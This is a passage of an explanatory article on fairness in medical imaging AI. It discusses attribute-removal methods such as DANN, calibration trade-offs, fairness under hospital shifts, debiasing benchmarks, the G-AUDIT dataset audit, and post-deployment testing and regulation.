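The diagnoses were fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and "No Finding", which means the X-ray shows nothing wrong. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The researchers compared six methods: ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two forms of adversarial training called DANN and CDANN, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training, which doesn't target fairness. DANN hides the attribute across all patients, while CDANN hides it among patients with the same label.

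The measure of fairness was how much more often a model missed illness in one group than in another. For the "No Finding" label, a miss means wrongly declaring an ill patient healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

The models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the gap that encoding can predict, which is about two thirds for the first pair and one third for the last.

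The corrections worked well on other patients from Boston. An ordinary model missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Both GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap while ranking patients about as well as the ordinary model.

Closing the gap could make the model less well calibrated. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of illness for each of 100 old and 100 young patients, and 30 of the old and 15 of the young turn out to be ill. The estimate is right for the old patients but 15 percentage points too high for the young ones. A doctor who orders a CT scan for anyone above 20% would scan all the young patients, although their actual risk was 15%.

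The usual measure, expected calibration error, repeats this comparison for every range of scores and averages the differences, giving more weight to ranges with more patients. The calibration gap is the difference in this error between two groups. For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger calibration gaps, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Some conflict between the two gaps is unavoidable when illness rates differ between groups, but it isn't visible if a developer reports only the gap in missed illness.

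### The same models at other hospitals

Accuracy carried over to the new sites fairly well. Models that ranked patients better in Boston generally did so elsewhere too.

Fairness was much less reliable. Yang and colleagues checked, for each of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. When the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. But in five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new sites. In three more it was positive but below 0.5, which made fairness in Boston a poor guide.

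One example, with a model trained at Stanford and moved to Boston, shows how this happens. At Stanford, it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. The new gap is

0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points.

The model got worse for both sexes, but much worse for women. A stricter correction at Stanford could have removed at most 0.1 of those 3.2 points, because there was almost no gap there.

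Since a developer usually can't test at every hospital in advance, the researchers compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the training site. They tested the rules on 42 combinations of new site, attribute and diagnosis, considering only models whose accuracy was close to that of the best ordinary one. For each combination, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap any of these models achieved. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training site. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap at new sites.

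This is the strongest result in favour of removal so far. It suggests that hiding an attribute can be worthwhile even when it doesn't help at the hospital where the model was trained, because the link between the attribute and the illness may not hold at another hospital.

The advantage may still be modest. MIT's announcement of the study, republished by Medical Xpress (2024), describes the adversarially trained models as only "slightly" fairer on new patients than those trained with methods such as GroupDRO. The published paper, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reports a p-value with 116 zeros after the decimal point for DANN's advantage over ordinary training. A comparison of 42 settings could not produce a p-value that small, so it apparently comes from the 1,000 random resamplings of those settings, and it is little evidence of how DANN would perform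 in a new setting. There is also less evidence on race than on age and sex, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race.

### Whether weaker encoding causes the fairness

A correlation across models doesn't show that encoding causes the gap, because some settings may increase both the encoding and the gap. For instance, a network that trains for longer could encode age more strongly and also rely more on a shortcut, such as the portable scanner used for frail patients. Removing age from its representation would then leave in place the shortcut that causes the gap. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

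The result for DANN is better evidence, because the researchers changed the training to weaken encoding and then measured fairness. But an adversary that removes cues to age can also remove cues to the scanner or hospital, and losing the scanner or hospital cues may be what helps at a new site. The probe was also linear, so the networks may have kept the information in a form it couldn't detect.

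In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, subtracting linear information about race barely changed the gap between racial groups. Both findings can be right, because Kim and colleagues edited frozen models and measured how well the models ranked patients from the same source, while Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and counted missed illnesses at new hospitals.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* offers a more direct test. The test trains a network to predict both the disease and the attribute, so researchers can strengthen or weaken the encoding of the attribute while keeping the data the same. If the fairness gap grows and shrinks with the encoding, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. In some of the radiology and dermatology cases the paper examined, shortcuts were not responsible for the unfairness. A developer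 who finds this should look for another cause, such as poor images or too few examples of one group, before trying to remove features.

### When hiding the attribute can beat ordinary training

Jones and colleagues worked out when removal can improve accuracy for each group. They divide the contents of an image into features that the illness causes, such as the look of a lesion, and features that the attribute causes, such as the pigment of the skin around it. They call data unbiased if the second kind of feature adds nothing to the first for predicting the label. The argument has three steps:

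1. Removal achieves something only if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute. An ideal ordinary model encodes it only if it helps to predict the label, so the training data must be biased.
2. Removal loses nothing only if the attribute doesn't help to predict the label in the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
3. If both sets of data come from the same source, they can't be biased and unbiased at once.

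The first step assumes that a network encodes only what its task requires, but the networks in earlier experiments encoded colour or race even when the task didn't require it. The second step doesn't depend on that assumption, since having less information never makes an ideal classifier more accurate. Tests on images from the training collection are therefore unsuited to finding accuracy gains from removal, which may explain why so many comparisons found none.

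The researchers then trained 660 networks on skin photographs, eye scans and chest X-rays, covering eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each: one with a group's images altered, one with some of that group's cases discarded, and one with some of them mislabelled. On the original data, removal never did better than ordinary training in two-way comparisons. It left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups.

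When the researchers trained models on biased data and tested them on unbiased data, removing features linked to the protected attribute helped the disadvantaged group only if the bias came from the altered images and the groups were easy to tell apart. They suspect that when groups are hard to tell apart, the faint signs of the attribute are more entangled with signs of the illness, so removing them also worsens diagnosis.

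The groups were easiest to tell apart in chest X-rays, which fits the results from Boston. Yang and colleagues worked mostly on these images, where removal has the best chance of working. A developer removing features linked to sex from a skin lesion model shouldn't expect the same benefit, because those groups were much harder to tell apart.

A realistic test of removal needs biased training data and unbiased test data. Unbiased test data is very hard to find, and a developer who had it could train on it instead. Researchers therefore add artificial biases, which are probably simpler than real ones, or test at other hospitals, whose records have biases of their own. If doctors at both hospitals overlook the same illness in the same group, a model can repeat the mistake and pass both tests.

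Developers can add training data instead of hiding information from the model. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added generated images to real tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Diagnosis became more accurate for underrepresented groups, especially on data from new sources, so fairness improved without levelling down.

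### Rankings that change with the test

Even without a change of hospital, the choice of dataset can determine which method looks best. Sarridis and colleagues included 12 methods and seven datasets in their shared software and compared methods on four of the datasets, with five runs per method. They tested all 12 methods on three of those four. The table gives six methods' accuracy, in percent, on the combination of label and misleading cue where accuracy was lowest.

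| Method | Needs labels for the cue | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0 | 94.0 | 84.6 |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | 84.9 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
| EnD | Yes | 54.6 | 94.7 | 47.5 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 48.9 | 66.4 | 20.0 |
| MAVias | No | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| JTT | No | 74.7 | 90.9 | 72.5 |

Domain-independent training ranked first of the 12 methods on UrbanCars and eighth on Waterbirds. EnD, which makes the representations of pictures more similar when they share a label but differ in the misleading cue, ranked third on Waterbirds and ninth on UrbanCars. Most methods designed for a single misleading cue did badly on UrbanCars, which has two.

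BAdd and MAVias performed best across the three. BAdd gives the network the misleading cue directly during training, so the network is less likely to learn it from the picture. MAVias uses other AI models to describe each picture in words, picks out the words irrelevant to the label, and trains the network to rely less on what they describe. Because MAVias needs no labels for the cues, its results are more useful to a developer with few records.

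The ranking also depends on the measure. On CelebA, JTT beat EnD by 20 points on the worst-served group but was a point behind on the average across groups. The researchers also tested seven methods on ImageNet-9, a set of pictures of everyday objects. One test replaces the object with a black box, and a low score is good because it means that the network can't identify the object from its background. SoftCon had the best score, 19.9%, but it recognised only 47.5% of the unaltered pictures, compared with more than 94% for each of the others, so its low score came mostly from poor recognition overall.

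The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so it can't show which methods improve on it. Alavi's ordinary network, which scored 20.0% on the worst-served group in UrbanCars, provides a rough baseline, and every method except GroupDRO beat it. GroupDRO's low scores may partly reflect its settings, because Sarridis and colleagues used the values recommended in each method's original paper and did not search for better ones. Its UrbanCars result also had a standard deviation of 14 points across the five runs, so a single run could have given a very different score.

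*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, found that studies of fairness in medical imaging also measured such different things that their results couldn't be combined on a common scale.

### Auditing the data before training

Some of these problems are visible in the data before anyone trains a model. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tool. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, described a forerunner.

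G-AUDIT measures the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute, from a patient's age to the size of the image file. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of lesions photographed in two different years, and 80% from one year are malignant but only 20% from the other. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing the year reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the year's utility is 0.28 bits. Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut when both are high, because a model can then infer it from the image and use it to predict the label.

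A model may be able to predict a patient's age from an image of a malignant lesion simply because older people have more of these lesions. When the illness affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate predictors for malignant and benign cases, so it doesn't overlook leakage among cases with the same label, as some audits do.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In their results, both measures run from 0 to 1:

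| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The biggest risks were the year and the original size of the image, which are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The network could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these risks.

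To estimate how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and set how closely it matched the label. They then trained a model and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. With a mark about as informative as the year, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2 in this worst case. Real attributes are harder to detect than the mark, so the actual loss should usually be smaller.

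The low score for skin colour means that skin colour hardly predicts malignancy in this collection, so a model would gain little from using it as a shortcut. But a collection with very few photographs of dark skin could produce the same score, and a model trained on that collection could still miss melanomas in dark-skinned patients. G-AUDIT checks for shortcuts and doesn't measure whether each group has enough pictures.

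It can also assess only recorded attributes, and race often isn't recorded. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* cites an evaluation of 23 public chest X-ray datasets that found race or ethnicity reported in only 17% of cases. Some attributes are also real evidence of illness, so a high score doesn't prove a flaw.

### Testing before and after release

Testing of a corrected model should start with patients from the hospital that will use it. Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the Boston study, gives this advice in MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, and adds that hospitals with enough data should train their own models. The tests should report missed illness, false alarms and calibration separately for each group, and compare them with results from an equally well-tuned ordinary model, because a narrower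 gap between groups may hide worse results for everyone.

Testing should also cover combinations of attributes. When Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, the model trained on X-rays and reports, it missed illness even more often in Black women than in Black patients or women overall.

Small groups make it harder to tell whether a corrected model stays fair. If a hospital has 50 ill patients from a group and the model finds 40 of them, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. A ten-point gap between two groups of that size may be chance. With 1,000 ill patients and the same detection rate, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points either way.

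If the developer also says that the model no longer encodes the attribute, the hospital needs to check this with new probes, including nonlinear ones, trained on the model's representations of its own patients and tested separately within each diagnosis. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for medical image embeddings, combines probes with several other tests for shortcuts. It cites evidence that directions linked to a bias can persist in embeddings after a method has supposedly deleted them. A hospital that only wants fair diagnoses can skip the probes if the error rates are good.

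A model that passes once still needs rechecking, because a new scanner or a change in the hospital's patients is also a distribution shift. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring each group's results and what happens to the patients. This is slow. The model's output doesn't show which illnesses it missed, so someone has to follow up patients it cleared or have a radiologist re-read a sample of their X-rays. A hospital that sees ten ill patients a month from a small group needs five months to collect the 50 in the example above, and even then it can detect only a large change.

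US regulation leaves much of this work to hospitals. As of 2024, the FDA didn't require anyone other than the maker to validate a medical AI model. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the agency had authorised had been tested for whether they improve patients' health. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) argues that hospitals have the most direct leverage because they decide what to buy. It offers them a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses for its vendor. It also proposes a tiered version for small hospitals, which may lack the patients and staff to do this alone.
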